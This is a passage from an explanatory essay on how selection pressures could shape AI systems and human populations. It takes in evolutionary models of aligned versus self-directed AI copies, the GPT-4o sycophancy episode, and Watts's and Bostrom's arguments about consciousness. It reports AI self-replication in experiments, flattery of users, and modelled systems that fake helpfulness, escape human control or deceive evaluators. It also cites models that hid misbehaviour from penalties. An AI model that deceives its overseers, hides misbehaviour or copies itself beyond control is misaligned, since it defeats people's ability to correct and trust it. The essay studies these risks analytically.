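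The two sides also disagree about the effect of having many breeders. Anyone can download and alter an "open-weights" model, so hobbyists, criminals and rival firms all help to decide which versions spread. Müller and colleagues think this resembles ecology more than farming, and that users and platforms can select for engagement or for evading filters even if the original developer selected for docility. Boudry answers that most dog breeds and crops also came from thousands of separate breeders with different aims, which makes it less likely that every line will develop the same dangerous trait. When a bad actor breeds a harmful AI, he says, the harm comes from human intentions, as it does when tobacco companies design addictive cigarettes. He is right that this isn't blind selection, but that doesn't make it safe. If a harmful variant spread better than the rest, diversity would delay its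 dominance but not prevent it.

In their July *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding itself can go wrong, because people can judge a complex AI only by its outward behaviour and so will miss rare but catastrophic failures. They add that some current AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments without explicit instructions to do so. They want regulators to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, because experts disagree about a danger that could include the collapse of society.

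Boudry responds that farmers also chose animals by outward traits for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He thinks excessive caution does harm too. For example, several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine for fear of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did.

The comparison with farming is weaker for rare failures. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every million tasks. A developer who runs 10,000 tests has a 99% chance of never seeing it. If the model then performs 100 million tasks a day, the disaster will happen about 100 times a day. A farmer who breeds a bad-tempered bull usually discovers the problem before it has many calves, but a developer may sell millions of copies of a faulty model before anyone notices. Human control over reproduction therefore doesn't make breeding safe, though the fault need not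 be selfishness.

Both sides accept that uncontrolled evolution of capable AI would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing AI agents that can replicate themselves. The two sides disagree about how close that danger is and whether breeding is safe in the meantime.

They may also disagree about how bad the outcome would be. Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral, by accident or because somebody releases them, but he doesn't expect this to end the world. He points out that computer viruses and the programs that detect them have been in an arms race for decades without a catastrophe, and that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. The parasite comparison is flawed because a parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, whereas an AI that competed with people for electricity might not need people at all. Competitors sometimes drive each other extinct. Boudry mentions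 the large animals that humans wiped out in the Ice Age, but adds that people would have tame AI on their side against feral AI, whereas those animals had no such allies.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a firmer way than intuition to judge how close the danger is, which is to ask of any AI system, "Can this system become a lineage?" The answer depends on whether the system can create new instances of itself, whether changes to its memory, tools or code persist in later instances, whether it can produce new variants, whether anything favours some variants over others, and whether it has access to outside resources such as cloud computing. Many commercial agents already have most of these features in some form. But people still decide when to make and run new copies, so the main feature to watch is a system's ability to create new instances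 of itself.

### The return of GPT-4o

GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for more than a year, shows how selection by users works. Many people grew attached to its warm and often flattering manner. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the flattery excessive. The company said one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. It also made GPT-5 warmer.

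Cowen's prediction fits these events well, because people kept the AI that pleased them. Hendrycks's example of a system that is awkward to switch off also fits, although there is no sign that GPT-4o planned any of this. But the trait that users rewarded was friendliness, which is very different from a drive for dominance. OpenAI's engineers later added the same quality to GPT-5 on purpose, so the case resembles dog breeding more than natural selection.

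OpenAI also kept control of reproduction throughout. Users' affection for GPT-4o delayed its withdrawal by about six months, but OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. A feral system would have kept running after its developer withdrew it, wherever it had copied itself.

Boudry's distinction between tame and feral passes this test but leaves out part of the problem. In April 2025 OpenAI controlled every copy of the model, yet its training made the model flatter users, partly because OpenAI had followed their ratings. Müller and colleagues ask who was in control when people bred sugar beet for more sugar and cannabis for a stronger effect. Boudry finds this question misleading because the beet has no plans. Both sides would presumably agree that people can breed something that is bad for them without losing control of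 its reproduction.

### Outcompeting people

The four premises are about which AI systems will spread. Either selfish or docile AI could become widespread without reducing the number of people. The title of Hendrycks's paper makes the further claim that selection favours AI systems over humans. He supports this mainly by comparing their abilities, including the speed and exact copying that digital hardware allows. He also calls automation "an indicator of natural selection favoring AIs over humans".

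Automation isn't a good measure of fitness, however. A translator who loses her job to a program can still have children, and the program gains copies only because customers pay for them. Calculators took over nearly all the world's arithmetic and multiplied into the billions without reducing the number of people. The growth of AI would reduce it only if AI and people needed the same scarce resources, such as land or energy, and people lost their share. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research expects any AI that replicates efficiently on its own to eventually divert resources that people need to survive. An AI that remains under human control would do so only if some people chose to give it resources that others need.

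Butler's comparison with horses helps show what else would have to change. The number of working horses fell sharply after tractors and lorries arrived, because their owners decided how many to breed. Nobody owns people in that way, and they mostly decide for themselves whether to have children. AI would reduce the number of people in the same way only if people lost that freedom, stopped wanting children or could no longer afford to raise them.

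## What do mathematical models of human and AI populations predict?

In 2026 several researchers published formal models of roughly the kind Cowen had asked Hendrycks for. Because their inputs are mostly assumptions, the models are useful for working out what follows from those assumptions and how much the results change when one assumption changes, but not for predicting what will happen.

The most detailed model comes from MIT. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) examine Butler's hope that machines would treat us well because they needed us. They find that need alone is not enough. If some AI systems help people, and people grow richer and spend more on AI of every kind, unhelpful systems gain as much as helpful ones without using any resources to help. Helpful systems will then become rarer unless people give something back to them in particular.

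### Insurance against a shared failure

Each running copy of an AI system in the model does one of two things. An aligned copy spends part of its resources on a service to people, such as public-health work, and so can pay for fewer new copies. A self-directed copy spends everything on making more copies. ("Aligned" here describes only what a copy does, whatever it may want.)

AI copies with the same weights, data and infrastructure form a lineage, and a shared failure, such as a power shortage, can stop all of them at once. Many will then return only if people restore them, and people may choose to restore the copies that have been helping. Helping therefore puts a copy at some disadvantage in every normal cycle of training and deployment, but can make it more likely to be restored after a failure.

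Selection can favour some of this insurance because a lineage's numbers multiply from one cycle to the next, so one disastrous cycle can undo many good ones. The lineage with the highest average *logarithm* of growth ends up largest, even if another leaves more copies in an average cycle.

The following numbers are only an illustration and do not come from the paper. In a normal cycle, which happens 90% of the time, a self-directed copy leaves 3 copies and an aligned one leaves 2. In a shared failure, which happens 10% of the time, people restore the aligned copies and none of the others, so an aligned copy leaves 1 and a self-directed copy leaves 0. If a share *f* of a lineage's copies is aligned, the lineage grows by a factor of 3 − *f* in a normal cycle and *f* in a failure. Its average logarithm of growth is

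0.9 ln(3 − *f*) + 0.1 ln *f*

This is highest when slightly increasing the aligned share, *f*, would lose as much in normal cycles as it would gain in failures. Then 0.9/(3 − *f*) = 0.1/*f*, which gives *f* = 0.3.

| Share of copies aligned | Copies left in an average cycle | Descendants of one copy after nine normal cycles and one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.70 | 0 |
| 10% | 2.62 | 1,451 |
| 30% | 2.46 | 2,288 |
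| 50% | 2.30 | 1,907 |
| 100% | 1.90 | 512 |

The lineage with no aligned copies does best in an average cycle but goes extinct at the first failure. The fully aligned lineage survives, but it gives up far more growth than survival requires. Over many cycles, the lineage with 30% aligned copies outgrows all the others, even if none of its copies cares about people or foresees a failure.

Selection favours the mixture only if the copies in a lineage act separately. If they all do the same thing in each cycle, the lineage can't spread its risk, and selection favours either full alignment or none. In the example, it would favour full alignment until a lineage could restore about 3% as many copies by itself as people could restore for it, and self-direction after that. When copies act separately, some alignment survives until that figure reaches 33%. Copies of one model often act alike, as they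 did in Anthropic's tests, so the all-or-nothing case may be more realistic than the mixture.

### How the insurance can fail

For the case where people offer restoration and no other reward, Lo and Zhao derive the share of aligned copies that selection favours:

*f\** = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*a*/(2*s* − 1)

A result below 0 means no alignment, and a result above 1 means full alignment. Here *p* is the chance of a shared failure in each cycle, and *c* is the fraction of its resources that an aligned copy gives up. People restore an aligned copy with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they target their help. The ratio *a* is the number of copies a lineage can restore by itself divided by the number people can restore for it. The *p*/*c* term is the value of the insurance. The term with 1 − *s* subtracts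 the protection that self-directed copies get through people's mistakes, and the term with *a* subtracts the protection a lineage can give itself.

In the example, *p* is 0.1, *c* is one third, *s* is 1 and *a* is 0. The formula shows what happens when one of these numbers changes.

| Change to the example | Favoured share of aligned copies |
|---|---|
| No change | 30% |
| People target with 90% accuracy | 19% |
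| People target with 80% accuracy | 0% |
| Lineages can restore a fifth as many copies as people can | 12% |
| Lineages can restore a third as many copies as people can | 0% |
| Shared failures happen in 1% of cycles | 3% |
| Helping costs a tenth of resources instead of a third | 100% |

People need to make few mistakes in choosing which copies to restore, because a self-directed copy restored by mistake gets that protection without giving up anything for it. People may also restore the systems they like best, as happened with GPT-4o, and liking a system is a poor guide to whether it is good for them.

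A lineage may also come to depend less on people. In the model, it can put resources into alignment or self-repair, and selection favours whichever restores more copies for the same resources. In the example, an aligned copy gives up a third of its resources and gets one copy restored. If using that third for self-repair restored more than one copy, selection would shift all of it to self-repair, and alignment would drop to zero in one step rather than gradually.

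People may also have only so many engineers and spare chips for restoration, so if the number of AI copies doubles, people can restore half as much per copy. Suppose each copy can restore 0.1 copies by itself, and people can restore 1 for each aligned copy. Selection then favours 21% alignment. If the AI population grows to a little over three times its original size, people can restore only 0.3 per copy, and selection favours no alignment, even though AI technology is the same and people are just as careful. This need not happen if the repair is something like a software patch, which can serve any number of copies. Lo and Zhao assume limited restoration in one part of the paper and patch-like restoration in another.

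Finally, people need a reason to keep checking which systems deserve help. Checking takes time and money, and much of the benefit goes to everyone. If everyone benefits equally, people who check do worse than people who don't, and checking dies out. In the example, if some people check perfectly and the rest restore at random, selection favours no alignment until more than 60% of people check. Below that level, those who check spend time and money and get nothing back. Checking can persist once a critical share of people do it, but only if they keep enough of the benefit for themselves. The model treats checking as an inherited trait that affects how many children people have, which is hard to believe because firms and regulators would mostly do this work for pay, though somebody would still have to fund it.

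Rewarding aligned systems in normal times works much better than restoring them after failures. In the model's version of Hamilton's rule, relatedness is replaced by 2*s* − 1, which measures how well rewards are targeted. Selection favours full alignment if the reward multiplied by this term at least offsets the fitness lost by helping. In the example, a perfectly targeted reward worth one extra copy would be enough, however rare failures were. Customers already pay for AI that serves them, so the version of the model without rewards leaves out most of today's market, although what customers pay for may not benefit people in general.

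### Would some alignment be enough?

To predict human numbers, Lo and Zhao add a second equation. People have a growth rate of their own. Aligned AI activity raises it, self-directed activity lowers it, and both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If these effects can grow without limit, the share of aligned copies that people need in order to survive is

harm / (benefit + harm)

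where each is the effect of one unit of AI activity. If a self-directed copy does as much harm as an aligned copy does good, people need at least half of all copies to be aligned. Selection in the example stops at 30%. So AI systems could go on helping people indefinitely because it paid them to, and still not help enough.

The outcome depends on whether AI can recover without people. If it can't, a shrinking human population restores fewer AI copies, so each failure does more damage and AI numbers fall. The human population then recovers. In a simulation of this case, the two populations rose and fell in turn, and Lo and Zhao prove that human numbers can't dwindle to nothing in this case. If AI can restore itself and, without human help, grow faster than the human population, nothing in the model stops the human decline.

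The outcome can also depend on chance. One set of 1,000 simulations started with the same populations and differed only in when failures occurred. In 52% of runs, alignment reached the level that people needed within ten human generations. In one of these, five failures in the first human generation slowed the growth of AI. This gave the human population time to grow, which increased its capacity to restore AI and so made alignment more worthwhile. In another run, with only one early failure, AI numbers grew too quickly, alignment disappeared and the human population declined towards zero.

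These results depend heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. The paper assumes that self-directed AI does harm and doesn't explain how the harm would come about. If it were zero, people would survive with no alignment at all. There is also no record of shared failures from which to estimate how often they happen. Lo and Zhao therefore tried 400,000 random combinations of values, with no rewards and with AI wholly dependent on people for restoration. Alignment was enough for people to survive in only 2.4% of them. Adding a reward worth 20% of a system's normal output raised the figure to 36%, and choosing more favourable ranges for four of the inputs raised it to 99.7%. Lo and Zhao warn that none of these percentages is a probability, because they chose the ranges themselves. The results are more useful for identifying which conditions matter than for estimating our chances.

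Another weakness is that the predictions about human numbers assume AI lineages are always at the share of alignment that selection favours. In the paper's simulations, lineages typically took between 600 and 2,200 cycles to get close to that share. At two cycles a year, that is 300 to 1,100 years, and AI development is unlikely to follow the same rules for that long.

In another 2026 model, Chakraborty treats the relationship as a mutualism, in which two populations benefit each other as bees and flowers do. According to Lo and Zhao, Chakraborty uses the model to look for stable balances between human and AI numbers. Finding such a balance would not show whether selection would preserve the helpful behaviour behind it.

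### When penalties reward pretence

People could also control AI more directly, by withholding chips or customers from systems they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao compare four types of system under such a penalty. Self-directed systems don't change their behaviour. Compliant systems actually help, which leaves them with 10% fewer copies. Displaying systems only look helpful, which leaves them with 15% fewer, and escaping systems copy themselves outside human control, which leaves them with 20% fewer. Evaluators misjudge self-directed and compliant systems 10% of the time, while displaying and escaping systems always avoid the penalty. In the table, 1 is the growth of a self-directed system that nobody penalises.

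| Copies lost as a penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Displaying | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Compliant systems grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A light penalty slows growth less than helping does, so self-directed systems still grow fastest. At 30%, actually helping avoids the penalty with the least loss of growth. At 90%, the evaluators' mistakes harm compliant systems so much that pretending to help works better.

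That upper limit comes from the evaluators' errors. By the paper's formula, if the evaluators were wrong less than about 5.5% of the time, compliance would win even under the harshest penalty. If pretending cost less than helping, no penalty would favour compliance. The costs of 15% and 20% are invented, but the behaviour has been observed. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models continued to misbehave but hid it.

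If people use penalties to align AI systems, the alignment may not last after the penalties end. Suppose helping people leaves a fully aligned system with 5% fewer copies per cycle than a self-directed one, and people later drop the penalties and restore systems at random. After 50 cycles, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed systems falls to about 8% of its starting value.

Enforcing penalties also requires people who can still manage without AI. An appendix treats this ability as insurance too, because it is a disadvantage in normal times but helps when AI fails. If keeping it reduces a person's offspring by 30%, and a major AI failure has a 6% chance of happening in each human generation, selection favours only 20% independence. Selection preserves less of this ability as AI becomes more reliable.

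### AI systems that design their successors

A copy in Lo and Zhao's model behaves much like its parent, but a system that designs its own successor might produce something quite unlike itself. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) represents this as a branching tree in which every program proposes new programs and no design ever recurs. People can't control what a program proposes, but they decide how much computing power its successors get, and that amount is the program's fitness.

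Average fitness can fall in Harris's tree, because a line of programs might design worse successors every time, whereas it can't fall in the simplest models of biological evolution, which have no mutation. A program's immediate fitness is also a poor predictor of its long-run success. Suppose program A triples its numbers in the first cycle, but its successors only replace themselves. Program B only replaces itself at first, but its successors double in every cycle. After four cycles, A has three descendants and B has eight.

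Harris proves that average fitness will approach the highest reachable level if fitness has a ceiling and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which can only make exact copies of itself. Locked copies preserve a lineage's progress, much as a developer might keep an old version running in case its replacements are worse.

High fitness is good for people only if they give computing power to the right programs. Suppose ability can earn a program up to 10 units, and deceiving its evaluators can earn it up to 3 more. The most able program then gets 10 units if it is honest and 13 if it deceives as much as it can. Under Harris's conditions, evolution pushes both ability and deception to their maximum. He suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. Programs might still cheat on the tests, but they would gain nothing by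 fooling people.

This result assumes that deception adds to fitness. If evaluators caught deception often enough that deceiving left a system with less computing power overall, deception would decline under the same mathematics. The systems in the model also don't communicate, borrow code from one another or react to what people do, though real AI systems can already do all three.

### People who let AI do the work

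Selection can also act on how people use AI. In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) extend Henrich's model of the collective brain, in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. They compare people who don't use AI with two kinds of user. "Complement" users ask AI for suggestions but do most of the work themselves, while "substitute" users let AI do most of it. They assume that AI brings a typical learner closer to the best person's skill level but also makes learners' results more alike, and that both effects are stronger for substitute users.

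In one of the paper's examples, complement use reduces the typical shortfall by 20% and the spread of results by 5%, and substitute use halves both. The table uses Henrich's formula with these reductions applied to the earlier shortfall of 8 and spread of 1, for 5,000 learners.

| How people use AI | Average learner, compared with the best person copied | Change in the group's skill per generation if everyone does the same |
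|---|---|---|
| Not at all | −7.4 | +1.1 |
| Complement | −5.9 | +2.2 |
| Substitute | −3.7 | +0.5 |

In a mixed group, where everyone copies the same person, substitute users have an advantage. But a group of only substitute users improves most slowly, because hardly anyone in it does much better than the person they copied.

To work out which habit spreads, Zhong and colleagues use replicator dynamics, a standard equation for populations in which successful strategies become more common:

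d*x*ₛ/d*t* = *x*ₛ(πₛ − π̄)

Here *x*ₛ is the share of people using strategy *s*, πₛ is their average payoff, and π̄ is the average payoff of the population. A strategy spreads if its payoff is above average. If a third of people follow each strategy in the table, the average payoff is −5.7. Substitute users are 2.0 above it, complement users 0.2 below and non-users 1.8 below, so only substitute use spreads. As it spreads, the average rises and the other two strategies fall further below it. In the paper's simulations, substitute use eventually took over the population. In this model AI comes to do more of the work, but people do not die out.

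Dividing people into groups can reverse the result. Zhong and colleagues split 1,000 simulated people into three groups. At the start, one group had no AI users, another had 10% complement users and the third had 10% substitute users. People copied the habits of those with more skill. When 85% of this contact was within their own group, complement use spread through all three groups. With no groups, substitute use took over. Like the cooperators in the earlier two-group example, complement users decline within a mixed group, but their groups do better than others.

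The reversal depends heavily on the model's parameter values. With other values and over 100 runs, complement use spread only when more than about 90% of contact was within the group. For the 85% simulation, the paper lists the same 20% reduction in shortfall for both kinds of user, which may be a misprint, because its argument works only if substitute users gain more. Group size also matters. With the numbers in the table, a group of fewer than about 115 people would do better if everyone were a substitute user, because a group that small has little variety to lose.

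There is some evidence that AI makes people's creative work more alike, but nobody has measured how this affects a society's skills over generations. The model also holds AI's effects on learners constant. If later systems made people's work more varied, or made discoveries that people could build on, substitute use might no longer slow a group down.

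## Would selection remove consciousness and enjoyment?

Lo and Zhao's equations track how many people and AI copies exist, but not what their lives are like. A world could be full of successful minds, none of which enjoys anything. Competition might favour minds that feel nothing, or it might force minds that can feel to spend all their time working.

Intelligence, consciousness and a sense of self are easy to confuse. Intelligence is flexible problem-solving. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is something it is like to have toothache. A system with a sense of self can represent itself as one thing among others. A chess program can beat every grandmaster and presumably feels nothing. A newborn baby can probably feel pain long before it can recognise itself in a mirror, and a robot may accurately model its own arms without feeling anything in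 them. Imagining the Digital Future's *Dangers arise as AI becomes humanlike* warns that many people in AI assume machines will become aware once they are clever enough. That may be true, but it needs a separate argument.

### The argument of *Blindsight*

Peter Watts, a novelist and former marine biologist, came across the problem in an afterword by Richard Dawkins. Dawkins listed consciousness among the great mysteries of biology because we can imagine a "meat robot" that does everything we do without being aware of any of it. Watts told this story to John Knych in *Peter Watts*, and said he thought about the puzzle for about 15 years before writing a novel about it.

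The aliens of Watts's *Blindsight* (2006) are intelligent and have advanced technology, but they are not aware of anything. One character concludes that such life is normal in the universe and that conscious beings are flukes. The argument behind the story, which Watts develops further in his endnotes, has four premises:

1. Complex problem-solving can happen without awareness.
2. Awareness uses time and energy, and distracts its owner from threats and opportunities.
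3. Awareness doesn't earn back what it uses.
4. In the long run, competition removes whatever uses resources without earning them back.

If all four are true, the eventual winners will probably be unconscious. Freethink's *Is your mind just a parasite on your physical body?* compares the self, on this view, to a parasite on the body.

In *Notes and References*, the endnotes to the novel, Watts suggests that consciousness mostly approves decisions that the rest of the brain has already made, "taking the credit for itself". He allows that art may need some self-awareness, but he counts this as a further drawback of consciousness, because beautiful music activates the same reward circuits as food and sex without helping survival. Rats that could stimulate their own pleasure centres by pressing a lever, he says, pressed it until they starved.

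Watts calls the book a thought experiment and hopes the argument is wrong. He also told Knych that his long list of references protects him from nitpickers but doesn't prove his argument, since anyone can find a peer-reviewed paper to support almost any idea about consciousness.

### How good is the evidence?

The novel is named after a real condition, blindsight. People with damage to the brain's main visual area may say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet point to a light there more accurately than they could by guessing. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues described a man, blind after two strokes, who walked down a cluttered corridor without hitting any of the obstacles. But blindsight is much poorer than ordinary sight, and patients seldom use it unless asked to. The philosopher Ian Phillips argues that they have faint conscious vision, which they hesitate to call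 seeing. Blindsight is therefore some evidence that simple tasks do not require awareness, but it is not evidence that unconscious vision is as good as conscious vision.

Skilled action is a better example. Experienced drivers can steer, brake and change gear while thinking about dinner, and pianists often play worse if they think about each finger. But both had to concentrate hard while they were learning.

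One case in the novel shows the same thing, although Watts uses it to argue the opposite. A man has lost the unconscious sense of where his limbs are, so he has to watch every step. The narrator imagines another character saying that this is the best consciousness can do on its own. A real patient, Ian Waterman, lost that sense at 19 and taught himself to walk again by watching his limbs and planning each movement. Walking this way was slow and exhausting, but conscious effort had solved a problem that his unconscious reflexes could not.

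Later studies have cast doubt on some of the other research. Watts cites Benjamin Libet, who found that brain activity starts to build up about a third of a second before people report deciding to move. In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues showed that random fluctuations in the brain could produce the same build-up without an unconscious decision. Watts also welcomed a 2006 study by Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues, in which people made better complicated choices after a distraction than after careful thought. Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 with about 400 people and found no advantage.

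The evidence that awareness uses a lot of energy is also indirect. Watts describes an experiment in which fruit flies that were good at learning lost to duller flies when competing for food. As he admits, the experiment was about intelligence, so it adds to the evidence that brains use a lot of energy but doesn't show that awareness does.

AI models can write working programs and hold long conversations, so they would be strong evidence for the first premise if we knew they were unconscious. But nobody has a reliable test for consciousness. Watts remarks in *Conscious AI Is the Second Scariest Kind* that few people will even admit that AI systems might be conscious.

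### Does awareness do anything?

Many scientists think that awareness is useful. In 1998 Robert Clark and Larry Squire played people a tone and then blew a puff of air at their eyes. If the tone was still playing when the puff came, people learned to blink at the tone whether or not they had noticed the connection. If a short silence separated the two, only people who had noticed the connection learned to blink. Awareness may therefore help an animal connect events separated by time, which would be useful in an unfamiliar place.

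Awareness may also help combine information. In the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, many unconscious processes in the brain compete for attention, and the winner's message goes out to all the others. This would explain why a person can see a snake, remember a warning, call out to a friend and step back, all after a single glimpse. It might also explain why conscious thought is slow, since only one message can go out at a time.

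Watts told Knych that theories of this kind describe computation without explaining why any of it feels like something. He thinks natural selection easily explains intelligence but not experience. This is a serious objection, but it also weakens his own argument. If we can't say what experience adds to the brain's processing, we can't say that experience uses extra energy. Watts's examples show at most that the kind of processing that goes with awareness in people is slow. Whether selection would remove experience depends on how experience is related to that processing.

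| If awareness… | Selection would… |
|---|---|
| does a useful job more cheaply than anything else could | keep it |
| comes free with some useful kind of processing | keep it for as long as that processing is the best available |
| comes only with an extra process that earns nothing | remove it |
| is a basic property of all matter | be unable to remove it |

The sound of a heartbeat, for example, is a by-product. It does nothing for the body, but no animal could lose it without changing how its heart pumps. Watts's argument works only if awareness is like the extra process in the third row.

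No theory of consciousness is settled, so we can't say which row is right. Watts says there are close to 100 theories, including the idea that all matter is slightly conscious, which he once thought a cop-out but no longer dismisses.

A simpler objection is that selection would have removed consciousness long ago if it were wasteful. Watts replies that the same argument would have applied to dodos just before people reached their island. The comparison is partly fair, because a trait can do well for a long time and then fail when a new competitor arrives, and unconscious AI might be such a competitor. But flightlessness probably saved dodos energy while they had no predators. So if consciousness is like flightlessness, it has been useful until now, and we would need to know what it was useful for before predicting when it will stop being useful.

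Human evidence may be a poor guide to other designs. Our conscious thought may be slow because neurons are slow, or because evolution had to build it from older parts. A digital mind might do the same work quickly and still be conscious. It might also do the work without any experience, even if animals could not. Competition between people and unconscious machines could then make consciousness rarer, even if it was never wasteful in humans.

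A character in the novel suggests people could engineer themselves "back into nonsentience" to improve their chances. She doubts this would count as winning, because she sees no difference between being dead and not knowing you are alive.

### When play stops paying

The idea that the human mind is a burdensome surplus is older than Watts. ForkLog describes a 1933 essay in which the Norwegian philosopher Peter Wessel Zapffe compared the mind to the antlers of a prehistoric deer that supposedly died out because its antlers had grown too heavy. But big antlers presumably evolved because they helped stags win mates, and much of what people enjoy may have evolved for a similar reason.

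In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Nick Bostrom imagines a future in which minds that can copy themselves compete intensely. Some spend part of their resources on play, art, humour and companionship, while others spend everything on growth. The second group gradually takes over, even if nobody attacks anyone and all would have preferred a different outcome.

Bostrom suggests that such pleasures have survived partly because they have been useful as signals. Dancing well or telling a good joke is hard to fake, so it shows possible mates and allies that a person has health, skill and spare resources. But minds that could inspect each other's code, or rely on certified test results, would have easier ways to learn the same things.

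Suppose a designer spends 10% of her working time on music, and clients take her playing as a sign of talent and pay her 20% more per hour. She earns 8% more than an equally talented colleague who spends all her working time on design, because 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. Then somebody invents a cheap test of talent. Both designers now get the higher rate, and the one who plays music earns 10% less than her colleague because she spends less time on design.

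Some of these activities might survive for other reasons. Play helps young animals to learn, and friendship helps people to cooperate, so minds that needed to learn and cooperate might keep something like both. Enjoyment could also survive without play. If pleasure is an efficient way to motivate a mind, selection would favour minds that took pleasure in the most profitable work, and they might love work that is dull. Bostrom would still think such a world much poorer than ours if the work was endless and repetitive.

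### Minds in pieces

Bostrom's other possibility is worse, because it might leave nobody to enjoy or dislike the work. A digital mind could buy services instead of doing everything itself, perhaps hiring one module to do its arithmetic, another to put its thoughts into words and a third to manage its affairs. Minds that insisted on doing these things themselves would lose business to those that hired the best module for each job. Eventually there might be no whole minds left, only specialised modules trading with one another. Bostrom describes a society more complex and productive than any in history, with no one in it whose welfare matters.

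This scenario needs two assumptions beyond ordinary competition. One is that small modules are more efficient than whole minds. Bostrom admits that bundles of abilities about as broad as a person's might work best. Today's teams of AI agents often lose information when one agent hands work to another, and a mind that keeps everything in one place avoids that loss. Better communication between modules would reduce this advantage.

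The other assumption is that splitting a mind into modules ends its consciousness. No single part of a human brain seems to be a person, yet together the parts are conscious. A market of modules might likewise be conscious as a whole, or some of its larger modules might be. Under global workspace theory, this would depend on whether messages go out to all the modules at once, which doesn't seem to happen much in a market where each module deals only with its own customers. Other theories could give a different answer.

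### Grow first, spend later

Bostrom's remedy was a singleton that could restrain the competition. Carl Shulman, who also described superorganisms that arise from such competition, argued in 2012 that patience might be enough in some cases. That depends on whether the sacrifice must be made only once or indefinitely.

Suppose two populations of digital minds start with equal resources, and each can grow by 10% a year if it reinvests everything. One cares only about growth. The other also values art, and supports it in one of two ways. It can use 10% of its resources at the start, for instance to build an archive, and then reinvest everything, or it can use 1% of its resources for concerts every year.

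| Years since the start | Art lovers' share of all resources if they pay 10% once | Their share if they pay 1% every year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47% | 47% |
| 100 | 47% | 27% |
| 500 | 47% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 47% | 0.004% |

After ten years the two methods have had about the same effect. The single loss puts the art lovers no further behind after that, but the yearly loss keeps multiplying their resources, relative to their rivals', by 0.99 each year. After *t* years, losing a fraction *k* each year leaves them with (1 − *k*)ᵗ times as much as their rivals. The gap becomes serious after roughly 1/*k* years, which is 100 years for a yearly loss of 1% and a million years for a yearly loss of one in a million.

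A group can lose share without dying out. After a century of going to concerts, the art lovers still have about 5,000 times what they started with. As with people and AI, they are in danger only if they and their competitors need the same scarce resources.

The art lovers could also spend nothing until there is no room left to grow. They would then hold half of everything and could spend it as they like. Shulman applied this reasoning to two civilisations that spread to other galaxies by sending out self-copying probes. The "Locusts" want only to expand, while the "Eudaimonians" want to fill the universe with happy lives but first expand almost as fast as they can.

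A probe needs a huge store of information to find its way and build more probes. Instructions to create happy lives at the end might add one part in a billion to that store. Since most of a probe is fuel and machinery, Shulman guesses the extra information would slow it by perhaps a trillionth. After 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts, which matters far less than chance events such as meteorite impacts.

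This is a permanent reduction in speed, not a one-time loss. In an endless universe, the faster civilisation would eventually surround the slower one and take nearly everything. But the universe is expanding, and distant galaxies are receding too fast for any probe to reach, so both civilisations would run out of reachable galaxies long before a trillionth difference in speed mattered.

Readers raised several objections to Shulman's argument. One was that waiting for billions of years takes a lot of self-control, though programming a probe to wait should be easier than finding a person who would. Another was that some probes might mutate and never stop expanding. Shulman had already pointed out that computers can compare copies and correct errors, which makes accidental mutation far rarer than in living things. This is a good answer for probes that copy fixed instructions, but a weaker one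 for minds that learn or redesign themselves on the way, because error correction can't stop a mind from deliberately changing its aims.

Another objection was that Locusts might attack anyone who had stopped to enjoy themselves, forcing the Eudaimonians to use all their resources for defence. Shulman thought the distances between stars would give some protection, and that a civilisation could at least use up its resources quickly on the lives it valued. To the worry that the probes might suffer during the journey, he replied that they would do little computing compared with the civilisation that followed, so their experiences would probably count for little in the total.

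The same plan could preserve consciousness even if Watts is right about its disadvantages. Unconscious probes could travel and build conscious minds when they arrived, provided their makers knew how to specify such minds.

Waiting is harder in a crowded market. Competitors are close by, the race may never clearly end, and each of them has to survive while it lasts. Once wages have fallen to the rent on a chip, as in the earlier example of emulations, a worker can't save anything or take even an afternoon off.

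## How do hive minds win or lose in fiction?

Other novelists invented aliens to argue about selection before Watts did. For more than a century, writers have set collective minds against human ones and decided who wins. They have to give some reason for the result, which we can compare with what biologists know about real colonies.

### From Wells to *Pluribus*

H. G. Wells's *The First Men in the Moon* (1901) was the first of many novels to depict an alien hive society, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Hive Minds*. Wells's moon is a giant anthill with hundreds of kinds of worker. Each moon creature trains from birth for a single job, with surgery if necessary. A mathematician's brain swells while his limbs shrivel, and young machine-minders grow up in jars with only their forelimbs sticking out. An enormous brain called the Grand Lunar rules them, but the creatures still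 have separate minds, so they don't form a hive mind.

Olaf Stapledon imagined the shared mind as both a menace and a blessing. In *Last and First Men* (1930), Martians who can think as one repeatedly devastate the Earth. In *Star Maker* (1937), the human narrator's mind joins with those of other species until a whole galaxy thinks together.

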